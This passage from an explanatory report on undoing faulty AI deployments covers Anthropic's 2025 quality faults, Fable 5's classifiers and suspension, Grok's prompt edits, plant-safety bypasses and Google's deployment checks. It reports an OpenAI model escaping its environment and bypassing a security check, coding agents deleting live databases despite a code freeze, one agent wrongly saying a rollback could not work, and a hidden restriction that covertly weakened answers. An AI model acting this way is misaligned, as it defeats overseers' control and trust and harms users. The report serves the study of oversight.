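Finding out what to undo is often harder than undoing it. On November 27, 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's models, began failing with errors. Anthropic wrote in a status page notice, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), at 10:34 that it had identified the cause and at 10:40 that it had deployed a fix. Software can easily count errors and raise an alarm when there are too many, but no such alarm goes off when a model's answers get slightly worse.

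Anthropic had this problem in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped. The table draws on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Start | Known extent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fixed from September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
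| Stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, and obvious errors in code | August 25 | Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days, Sonnet 4 for about eight | Rolled back on September 2 |
| The software that chooses each next word sometimes chose badly | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

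The misdirected requests became a serious problem only after August 29, when engineers made a routine change to how they shared work among servers. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some fared much worse, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

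The word-choosing fault began with an earlier quick fix. To write each word, a model gives every candidate a probability, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the software occasionally dropped the most likely candidate because different steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug they didn't know about, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. Once it was gone, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

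The case is another reason to test the removal of a temporary fix, even after correcting the problem it was for.

These faults lasted much longer than the flattery in GPT-4o. The trouble with Sonnet 4 lasted almost a month, according to Anthropic status notices quoted in Willison (2025). On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025) that staff had identified the causes. Anthropic admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company did not say what share of requests the second and third faults had affected.

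Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that serve its users. Six months later, it again had trouble finding the cause of a problem, this time the bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It affected only some sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10, about two weeks after releasing it.

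The bug was in a different layer of Anthropic's software from the 2025 faults, so the failure does not prove that Anthropic broke its promise. But both reviews describe evaluations that did not reproduce what users were reporting. In the 2026 review, Anthropic said that specific examples sent in by users had allowed it to find and fix the problems. It did not say how many people the problems had affected, or which evaluation had shown the 3% drop.

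### Adding or retuning a safety classifier

A classifier can block one kind of request while the model keeps answering the rest. Changing the classifier's threshold can be as quick as editing a prompt, but teaching it a new distinction requires writing examples, retraining it and testing it again.

A hurried team is more likely to test whether the classifier stops the requests that caused the alarm than whether it allows the many harmless requests that look similar. Blocking too much is the usual side effect, and developers sometimes accept it deliberately.

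Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon, and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while staff built a more precise filter.

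Staff spent several weeks correcting the classifier. They rewrote the rules for what it should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data, and retrained and tested it. In August Anthropic reported that the new version reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. The company said the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests but didn't report how many it missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

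Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction at launch. It could, without telling the user, weaken its answers to requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). AI researchers protested within hours, and the next day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. It warned that the classifiers might block more harmless requests while it refined them.

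The company estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. A Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), adds that it affected fewer than 0.1% of organizations and that in November an Anthropic representative again called it a mistake.

The numbers are small, but hiding a filter is a bad idea for any developer that depends on complaints to find its errors. Users can report a block they see, but if they get a deliberately poor answer, they will probably assume that the model isn't very good at the task.

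### Switching off a feature

A developer can use a feature switch to turn off web search or code execution almost at once. Technology companies do this often enough that Stan (2026) described it as a pattern in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

Turning something off needs testing too, because other parts of the system may depend on it. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 began when engineers turned off a tool that nobody seemed to need. If a developer turns off a language model's tool, the system prompt may still contain instructions to use it, and the model may guess at facts it would otherwise have looked up. The developer should at least test a few conversations that would normally use the tool.

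Turning a feature back on can take much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its internal security, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company restored code execution only in a more limited and secure form, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Many stayed paused pending a move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, which had stopped along with everything else.

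### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Withdrawing a model is the most drastic remedy. The developer doesn't need to test whether it will stop the misbehavior, but every customer loses the model, including the great majority who had no problem with it.

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it because of a US government order. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given to a small number of trusted organizations. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

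The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness.

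Anthropic complied but disagreed. It argued that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It also said that no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases. The comparison with weaker models is a strong argument if accurate, because withdrawing Fable 5 would then have kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The government may also have had reasons it left out of the letter.

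The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days. By then Anthropic had done two things:

- It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.
- It had promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

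Anthropic did not say which of these, if any, the government had required. Neither its statement nor its later announcement includes the text of the order or Amazon's report, so the conditions for the model's return remain unknown.

The new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, programmers put up with this to keep attackers from something they could get elsewhere. In September 2026 the company released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model's newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of the improvement came from letting people use the model to find weaknesses in software, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic had thus relaxed part of the restriction behind the dispute within about three months.

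### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

OpenAI voluntarily withdrew a model in 2026, before the public had used it. The model could work on a problem for very long periods without supervision, and some OpenAI staff had monitored access to it. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) that it had paused this access because the model did things that the company's usual tests had not revealed.

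In one case, the model got out of its restricted environment and posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on an internal channel. In another, it bypassed a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. Earlier models had usually stopped at such obstacles. OpenAI's safeguards judged one action at a time, so a series of individually acceptable actions could end in a result nobody would have approved.

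During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the model's whole series of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

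This is closer to good plant practice than any of the public cases. OpenAI exposed a small group first, watched them, stopped when something went wrong, and tested the repair against the original failures before restarting. The test was limited because it recreated only a few situations, and the model did not always attempt the same bad action in them. The monitor also interrupted legitimate work, and OpenAI was still adjusting it in July.

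The pause also could not undo everything the model had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other people had seen its method and used it in their own work.

OpenAI did not disclose when the pause began, how long it lasted, how many incidents there had been, or what share of bad actions the new monitor caught. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the company stopped promptly or how much safer the restored model was.

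### OpenAI's promises after GPT-4o

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, made-up facts and a bad personality, as possible reasons to block an update, even if it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, add tests for flattery, let volunteers try certain updates early, and announce small updates with their known limitations.

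In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and so seems to have acted on the promise to block launches. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps of a task it had carried out, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, not to stop a launch.

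On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. In OpenAI's health tests, the average answer became about 12% shorter. But Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8.

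The score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. OpenAI reported a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new score. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

OpenAI disclosed these losses, which it might not have done in 2025, but it showed the factual error rates only in a chart, without exact figures. It still released the update. This was consistent with its promise to consider factual errors as a reason to block a launch, because it had not said how many more errors would be too many.

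## Unauthorized changes and the Grok edits of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic approved their own hotfixes, including the ones they later regretted, but an organization may not learn of an unauthorized change until something goes wrong. The person responsible may be careless, stubborn, overconfident or the owner of the company, and a measure that stops one of these people may not stop the others.

### Four ways to break the same rule

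At the pharmacy chain, a new engineer might fix what she takes for a typo in the chatbot's system prompt without knowing that the approval rule covers wording as well as code. She would have asked for approval if someone had told her she needed it.

A colleague might knowingly bypass the review and paste a line straight into the live system because he is sure it is right and the safety lead is slow to reply. He may still sincerely want to help the customers.

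Another engineer might have permission only to add refusals at night, but rewrite the chatbot's advice on vitamins instead. The software would accept this unauthorized edit because she has access to the whole prompt.

The chain's owner might also phone the engineer on call and tell him to make the chatbot recommend the chain's own painkiller by morning. Whether this edit is unauthorized depends on the company's rules about owners. If they give the owner the final say over prompts, her order is an approval. If they require the safety lead's approval for every edit, an edit made on her order alone is unauthorized, even if nobody in the company dares to say so. Many companies probably have no rule about this, so the engineer has to decide at short notice whether to refuse the person who pays him.

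### The emergency air hose at Illiopolis

On April 23, 2004, a reactor making PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, began emptying onto the floor of a plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois. The vapor exploded within about five minutes, killing five workers and severely injuring three. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) traces the release to an operator who had probably disabled a safety device without permission.

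The device was an interlock that kept the valve at the bottom of the reactor shut whenever the pressure inside exceeded 10 pounds per square inch. Borden Chemical, the plant's previous owner, had given operators a way to bypass it because, if a reaction got out of control, they might have to open the valve under pressure and let the batch flow into an empty reactor as well. An operator could unplug the valve from its controls and open it with an emergency air hose. The written procedure required a supervisor to authorize this, but the supervisor did not have to be present, and the equipment kept no record of the hose being used.

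The operator died, so the board had to reconstruct what he did. He was cleaning reactor D306 and had gone downstairs to drain the washing water. The reactors stood in groups of four, and D310 had the same position in its group as D306 had in its own. He probably walked to D310 by mistake. Its valve would not open because D310 was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 pounds per square inch, and he probably thought the valve was faulty. Investigators found the normal hoses disconnected and the emergency hose attached.

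The hoses show that somebody bypassed the interlock, but not whether he had permission. The board relied on the shift supervisor's statement that the operator had not asked for it. The supervisor had some interest in saying so, but his account is believable because another operator at the plant had used the hose without authorization about 60 days earlier and sent a live batch to the wrong tank.

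It is still unclear whether the operator knew he was breaking the rule. After the February incident, Formosa Plastics retrained operators on the need for approval, but investigators found no records showing whether he had attended. If he had, he probably skipped the approval knowingly. Or he may have thought that the rule applied only to reactors in use, and that he was dealing with a tank of dirty water.

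The operator would have had to climb the stairs to ask what was in the reactor, because operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios. Under Borden, each area had a group leader who knew when it was safe to use the hose and could usually get the shift supervisor's permission. Formosa abolished the group leader posts on the day it took over the plant in 2002, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole site.

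Asking permission might not have saved anyone either. If the operator had reported a stuck valve on D306, a supervisor who knew that D306 was out of use for cleaning might well have agreed to the bypass without going to look, and the operator would have gone back to D310. In 1992 a hazard review at the plant had recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose require a supervisor's key, but Borden adopted neither recommendation.

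An accident at Formosa's Delaware City plant in 2005 shows how easily this kind of mistake can happen despite an approval step. The plant had put two locks on each bottom valve and given the keys to two people. The control room operator handed over the second key, as the policy required, without leaving the control room. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

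Formosa also had a recent warning at Illiopolis. After the February incident, its own investigators asked for a redesigned bypass by April 1. Staff met several times but were still trying to agree on a design when the reactor emptied. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed the two companies' decisions, not the operator's disobedience, as root causes. Those decisions included Formosa's reliance on a written procedure to control a hazard that could kill people.

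When managers tolerate a bypass, it becomes even less clear whether the change is authorized. At a Bayer plant in West Virginia, workers bypassed an interlock meant to stop them from adding a highly reactive chemical at the wrong time, and the vessel exploded. ISHN quotes investigators as saying that workers had done the same in earlier operations "with managers' knowledge". The bypass may still have been unauthorized on paper, since knowing about a change is not the same as approving it, but the workers had good reason to think that nobody objected.

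### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on his social network, X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), Grok temporarily refused to use such sources in its answers.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed" xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reports that xAI reversed the edit after users pointed it out.

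On this account, the employee sounds most like the new engineer who doesn't know she has to ask. But Babuschkin did not say whether xAI required approval for prompt edits at the time. If it didn't, the edit was a bad decision by someone free to make it, and the fault lay with whoever had let any employee edit the prompt. His remark about the employee's old job doesn't help settle this. xAI did not publish the employee's own account.

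At least the wording was public. Anyone could read the instruction and judge what it was for.

### May 2025: the edit at 3:15 in the morning

On May 14, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of a genocide. Journalists and courts have widely disputed this claim. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of farm murders and an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

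xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies and values. xAI said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". It promised to publish its prompts, add checks on employees' edits and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, though these promises are only as good as the controls behind them.

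By then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI had reversed the edit.

In a reply to a user, Grok attributed the edit to "some rogue employee". This isn't evidence of who made the edit, because Grok had no independent information about that and was probably elaborating on xAI's statement. In that statement, xAI didn't say that an employee made the edit, although its promise to stop employees from editing without review strongly implies it.

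"Circumvented" suggests that someone knew about the review and avoided it. The word would also fit an engineer who had access to the live prompt for some narrower purpose, or an executive who told a subordinate to skip the review. VentureBeat could not tell whether the edit was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's gesture or an experiment that went wrong. Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, which made people suspicious of him, but because his views were public, an employee could also have made the edit to please or embarrass him.

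xAI later gave the same edit as the reason for a second problem, a reply in which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. This is harder to assess because xAI had described the edit only as concerning "a political topic" and had not published the text. An instruction about South Africa alone would not obviously make a chatbot doubt the Holocaust. A broader instruction, for example to distrust official accounts, might do both.

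### July 2025: instructions that xAI thought it had retired

The July episode involved two easily confused changes a few days apart. xAI made the first one openly. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI updated Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, instructing it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) adds that the prompt required such claims to be substantiated and instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

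The second change went live on the night of July 7. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references appeared in replies to people who had not asked for them. In a letter to Musk, which Josh Gottheimer's office published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), three members of Congress complained that Grok had also posted instructions for raping users of X.

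xAI apologized and gave a much fuller explanation than in May, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that ran before the Grok bot wrote its replies had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon on July 8, when xAI switched the bot off.

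Staff removed instructions to see which ones caused the behavior, and blamed three lines:

- Grok was not to be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct".
- It was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It was to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values and match hateful posts earlier in a thread. This is consistent with Musk's statement on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". In an August letter to lawmakers, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple".

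This failure differs in kind from the one xAI reported in May. This time xAI did not claim that anyone had lacked permission. Someone presumably had the authority to release the update, but it did something its developers had not intended. Knight Capital similarly reactivated its old code by accident. A rule about who may edit the prompt would not have stopped the July update, because the people who released it were apparently editing something else.

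xAI's explanation leaves one awkward question open. If the instructions were outdated, xAI had presumably used them before, and Grok had not spent that period praising Hitler. One of the lines in the old set told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and Fortune reports that xAI had put a similar warning in the prompt about two months earlier. Something else must have been different in July. It may have been the underlying model, or the way the old lines combined with new ones.

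The obvious candidate for a contributing cause of the July failure is the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI had added deliberately a few days before. It is very close in meaning to one of the outdated lines that xAI blamed. According to The Decoder, xAI removed the line from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but a similar one appeared in the prompt of its next model, Grok 4. xAI may have removed the line simply as a precaution. But if the line contributed, the failure came partly from a change that xAI had made on purpose and, as far as anyone knows, with full approval. xAI published the lines it blamed but not the results of its experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line mattered.

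### When the owner wants a different answer

Musk also complained publicly about Grok's answers, and xAI changed them. In one case, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, reports that Grok's answer then became "low fertility rates", a favorite concern of Musk's.

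*The New York Times* tested thousands of Grok's answers over several months. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, most clearly on government and the economy. Its answers on social subjects such as abortion still leaned left. Most of the changes came from short edits to the prompt, which are quick and inexpensive to make.

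These reports don't show that Musk's changes were unauthorized. He ran the company, and its rules may have let him decide what the prompt said, or his staff may have put each edit through the normal review. The changes show how much the label "unauthorized" depends on who has the power to apply it. In February an employee made Grok kinder to Musk without asking, and xAI disowned the edit. When Musk asked for changes, xAI had no reason to call them unauthorized, but that didn't help users who got slanted answers.

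Outsiders can also suspect an instruction that was never given. In July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, although its prompt did not instruct it to. xAI, quoted by Willison, explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and so looked up what its maker had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. Anyone who had seen only the answers could reasonably have guessed that an employee had tampered with the prompt again.

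### How good is the evidence for "unauthorized"?

xAI's May statement called the change "unauthorized", which was the company's own finding about its own staff and systems. To check it, an outsider would need to know which account made the edit, what access it had, and which required approval was missing. VentureBeat noted at the time that xAI had given no names or technical details. Two months later, lawmakers were still asking, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), whether xAI had departed from its usual process on May 14 and what checks it had since put in place. No independent inquiry had answered these questions by then.

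xAI probably had the answers. It gave the time of the edit to within about a quarter of an hour, so it presumably had a log, and such logs usually record the account as well.

xAI's description of the edit as unauthorized is plausible, but the published evidence does not rule out an edit that someone senior had ordered. The edit made Grok bring up South Africa under posts about baseball, and a company that wanted to spread the claim about South Africa would probably have done it less conspicuously. The replies also stopped within hours. But a badly written approved edit would have produced the same replies, and xAI would have had the same reason to reverse it. Calling the edit unauthorized also suited xAI, because it attributed the edit to one person's misconduct rather than the company's judgment.

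xAI's response compares poorly with the investigation at Illiopolis, where outside investigators interviewed more than 80 people, examined the valves and hoses, and published an account that others could dispute. American nuclear plants have to name similar past events in their reports, but xAI's May statement did not mention the February incident in which, by the company's own account, an employee changed the same chatbot's prompt without asking anyone.

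Even if the change was unauthorized, that excuses xAI less than it seems to. If one person could bypass the review at three in the morning and change what Grok told everyone on X, the review was a weak safeguard. The board reasoned the same way about the air hose at Illiopolis.

The label "unauthorized" also wrongly implies that approval would have made the edit acceptable. Nypro's managers approved the bypass at Flixborough, and it was still unsafe. If a tired reviewer at xAI had approved the South Africa instruction at 3:14, Grok's replies would have been just as bad, and xAI would have had to explain why its review had passed the instruction. A company that checks only whether edits were authorized will miss harmful edits that were approved.

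### AI agents that change live systems

Since 2025, some unauthorized changes have had no human author. Companies increasingly let AI agents work on their software.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, even though he had ordered a code freeze, which barred any changes. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one and found that it worked, as he wrote in a post that appears in LatestLY (2025).

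OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent, but the entry's summary is AI-generated, and Lemkin's own account is the better source. The entry also says that the agent made up data to cover its error. Inventing data would be consistent with how language models often fail, but it is much harder to show whether the agent meant to hide anything.

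Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called its agent's deletion of the data "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Replit then began separating the databases its agent works on from the live ones.

A more damaging case followed in 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental businesses. On April 24, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental businesses could not find the records of customers who had arrived to collect their cars. The account comes mainly from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

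News reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says the company recovered its data two days later. The Indian Express's *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial backup with significant gaps, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says some data from recent months could not be fully recovered. The reports may have been written at different stages of the recovery. A partial recovery seems the safest reading, since two of the three reports support it.

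Both deletions were unauthorized because nobody with authority over the databases had approved them. Asking whether the agent knowingly broke the rule is less helpful, because a model asked to explain a mistake will generally write something that sounds like an explanation, whether or not it is accurate. Replit's agent had just been wrong about something as simple as whether a rollback would work. The PocketOS agent later apologized, listing the rules it had broken and writing that it had "guessed instead of verifying", which several outlets called a confession.

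The engineer who exceeds her permission to add refusals is a closer match. Lemkin and Crane had each given an agent a job, and the agent could reach much more than the job required. Their instructions limited what the agents were supposed to do but couldn't stop them from doing more. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Formosa had made the same mistake by relying on a written procedure to restrict the use of an air hose that any operator could connect.

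## Controls on who may change a live system

A mechanism that prevents a change works even on people who don't know the rule against it or choose not to follow it. At Illiopolis, only a written rule restricted use of the emergency air hose. If using the hose had required a supervisor's key, the operator would at least have had to ask someone.

### Permits, keys and registers at a plant

A site usually starts by naming the people who may approve each kind of change. An honest newcomer can use the list to find out whom to ask, but the list doesn't stop anyone from making a change without approval.

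A permit to work controls the job itself. The person responsible for the equipment signs a form stating which item the crew may work on, what they may do to it, what precautions they must take and when the permission ends. The crew's supervisor signs too. The permit stops a crew from gradually taking on work that nobody agreed to, but only if they asked for one.

A lock stops people from making a change without permission. For example, a site can lock open the valve beneath a relief valve so that nobody can isolate the relief valve, or fit a safety bypass that works only with a key. The weak point is the decision to hand over the key, as at Delaware City. The keys there evidently fitted more than one reactor. If each reactor had had its own key, the locks on the wrong reactor would not have opened.

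A bypass register lists every safety device that is out of service, with the reason, the approver and the expiry date. People can use it to find forgotten bypasses and to check what else is already disabled before they approve another. But someone who bypasses a device without permission is unlikely to write it down. To find unrecorded bypasses, someone has to walk round the plant and compare the equipment with the register. Software can make the same comparison automatically.

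### How Google checks software before it runs

Ordinary software permissions work like the plant's list of names. They control which accounts may install software on a live system, but someone with the right account can install almost anything. Google's *Deploy only what you trust* gives the examples of a developer who installs a test version by accident and someone in a hurry who skips the tests.

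Google runs its own services on a system called Borg, which starts programs on tens of thousands of machines. Google (2019) announced a check that examines the program as well as the person installing it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the design as it stood in May 2024:

1. An engineer proposes a change to the source code, and at least one other engineer has to approve it. The owners of the affected system must also approve.
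2. A locked-down build system, which the engineers cannot interfere with, turns the source code into a program. It issues a signed certificate that records the source, the build settings and a hash of the program.
3. Someone responsible for the service asks Borg to run the program. Borg compares the certificate with the service's policy and refuses to start a program that doesn't comply, even if the person asking has permission to install software.
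4. At least once a day, another program checks what is running against the current policies and notifies the service's owners of any violation.

A hash is a short value calculated from the contents of a file. Finding two files with the same hash takes "an almost insurmountable amount of work", as Shopify puts it, so if someone alters the program after the build, its hash will no longer match the certificate.

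Changing a service's policy also requires a review. Otherwise an engineer could loosen the policy, install what she liked and tighten it again. Settings that staff supply when they install a program need the same review as code. At an AI company, those settings can include a system prompt.

Google acknowledges several gaps in the design. Services without sensitive data may have a looser policy or none. Google often can't apply the same review to code from outside the company. It also says that human review before installation doesn't suit the trial-and-error development of machine-learning code. It uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't describe them. An AI company that copied this exception could leave much of its most important work without human review before installation.

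Google built the system mainly to protect users' data. The design is good evidence that a large company can enforce such a check, but it doesn't show how well the check works, because Google does not publish how many unauthorized changes the system has blocked.

### One prompt edit, from draft to live service

Suppose the pharmacy chain builds a small version of Google's system and stores its chatbot's prompt with the code. An engineer wants to add a line telling the chatbot never to suggest a dose for a child under two.

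She writes the line in a draft. Her account can propose changes but can't alter the live prompt. This limit would also have stopped the new engineer who corrected a typo and the colleague who pasted a line straight into the live system. If an AI agent's account has the same limit, the company depends much less on whether the agent follows its instructions.

The safety lead reads the line, looks at the test results and approves it. The system attaches the approval to that exact text, so the engineer needs a new one if she alters a word. A handbook from Google describes code review as a form of multi-party authorization, meaning that one person can't complete the action alone. The system therefore has to reject an approval from the author's own account. If an AI agent wrote the line at the engineer's request, the system should also reject her approval, because she would in effect be approving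 her own edit.

The build system then packages the prompt with the rest of the software and signs the package. Before loading it, the server checks the signature and the hash. If an intruder has altered the prompt on its way to the server, the check fails and the server keeps the old version. A valid signature proves that this is the text the safety lead approved, but not that she was right to approve it.

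Once the line is live, another program regularly compares the running prompt with the approved one. It has to examine the text the model actually receives, because a check of the stored prompt alone could have missed the outdated instructions that a code update added to Grok's prompt in July 2025. Google's review covers settings that staff supply at installation, but a program may also fetch text from a database while it is running. A company may well keep its prompts in such a database so that staff can edit them quickly, and the database then needs its own control.

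More frequent comparisons also find unauthorized edits sooner. If someone makes an edit at a random time, a daily check will find it after 12 hours on average, and a check every five minutes will find it after two and a half minutes. The outdated instructions were in Grok's prompt for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, so a daily check would have had only a two in three chance of running in that time.

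### Emergency access and the log

If a chatbot were recommending dangerous doses of a painkiller at two in the morning, the normal approvals would take too long. Break-glass access lets the engineer on call bypass them, but the system logs what she does and someone reviews it afterwards.

At Google, a developer who uses the emergency route must give a justification. The system stores it with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check keeps looking for programs started this way. Google also needs the emergency route in case the checking system fails and blocks every installation.

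An engineer can still get break-glass access by falsely claiming an emergency, but her claim will be visible to others. Someone still has to act on the notification. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the warning e-mails.

A company can also make the emergency route narrower than normal access. If that route offered only a menu of refusals that the safety lead had approved in advance, the engineer on call could add one in seconds but could not change anything else, such as the advice on vitamins. But the menu may not include the refusal she needs, so the company would still want a broader route that required a second person.

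The person who makes an edit must not be able to erase the record of it. The system can send each log entry to a separate store, run by another team, that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous entry, so deleting or altering an entry in the middle of the log causes a mismatch.

The table lists what each control would do about an unauthorized prompt edit.

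| Control | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate author and approver roles | A newcomer's typo fix, or a line pasted straight into the live prompt | An edit by someone who holds both roles |
| Two-person approval | An edit by one person, or by an intruder with one stolen account | Two people who collude, or an approver who doesn't read the edit |
| Signed releases | An alteration after approval | A harmful edit with a valid approval |
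| Break-glass access | Secret use of the emergency route | A false claim of an emergency |
| Protected log | An attempt to hide or deny the edit | The edit itself |
| Automatic comparison | An unapproved version that would otherwise stay in place | Harm before the next check |

### Do the reviewers still read the changes?

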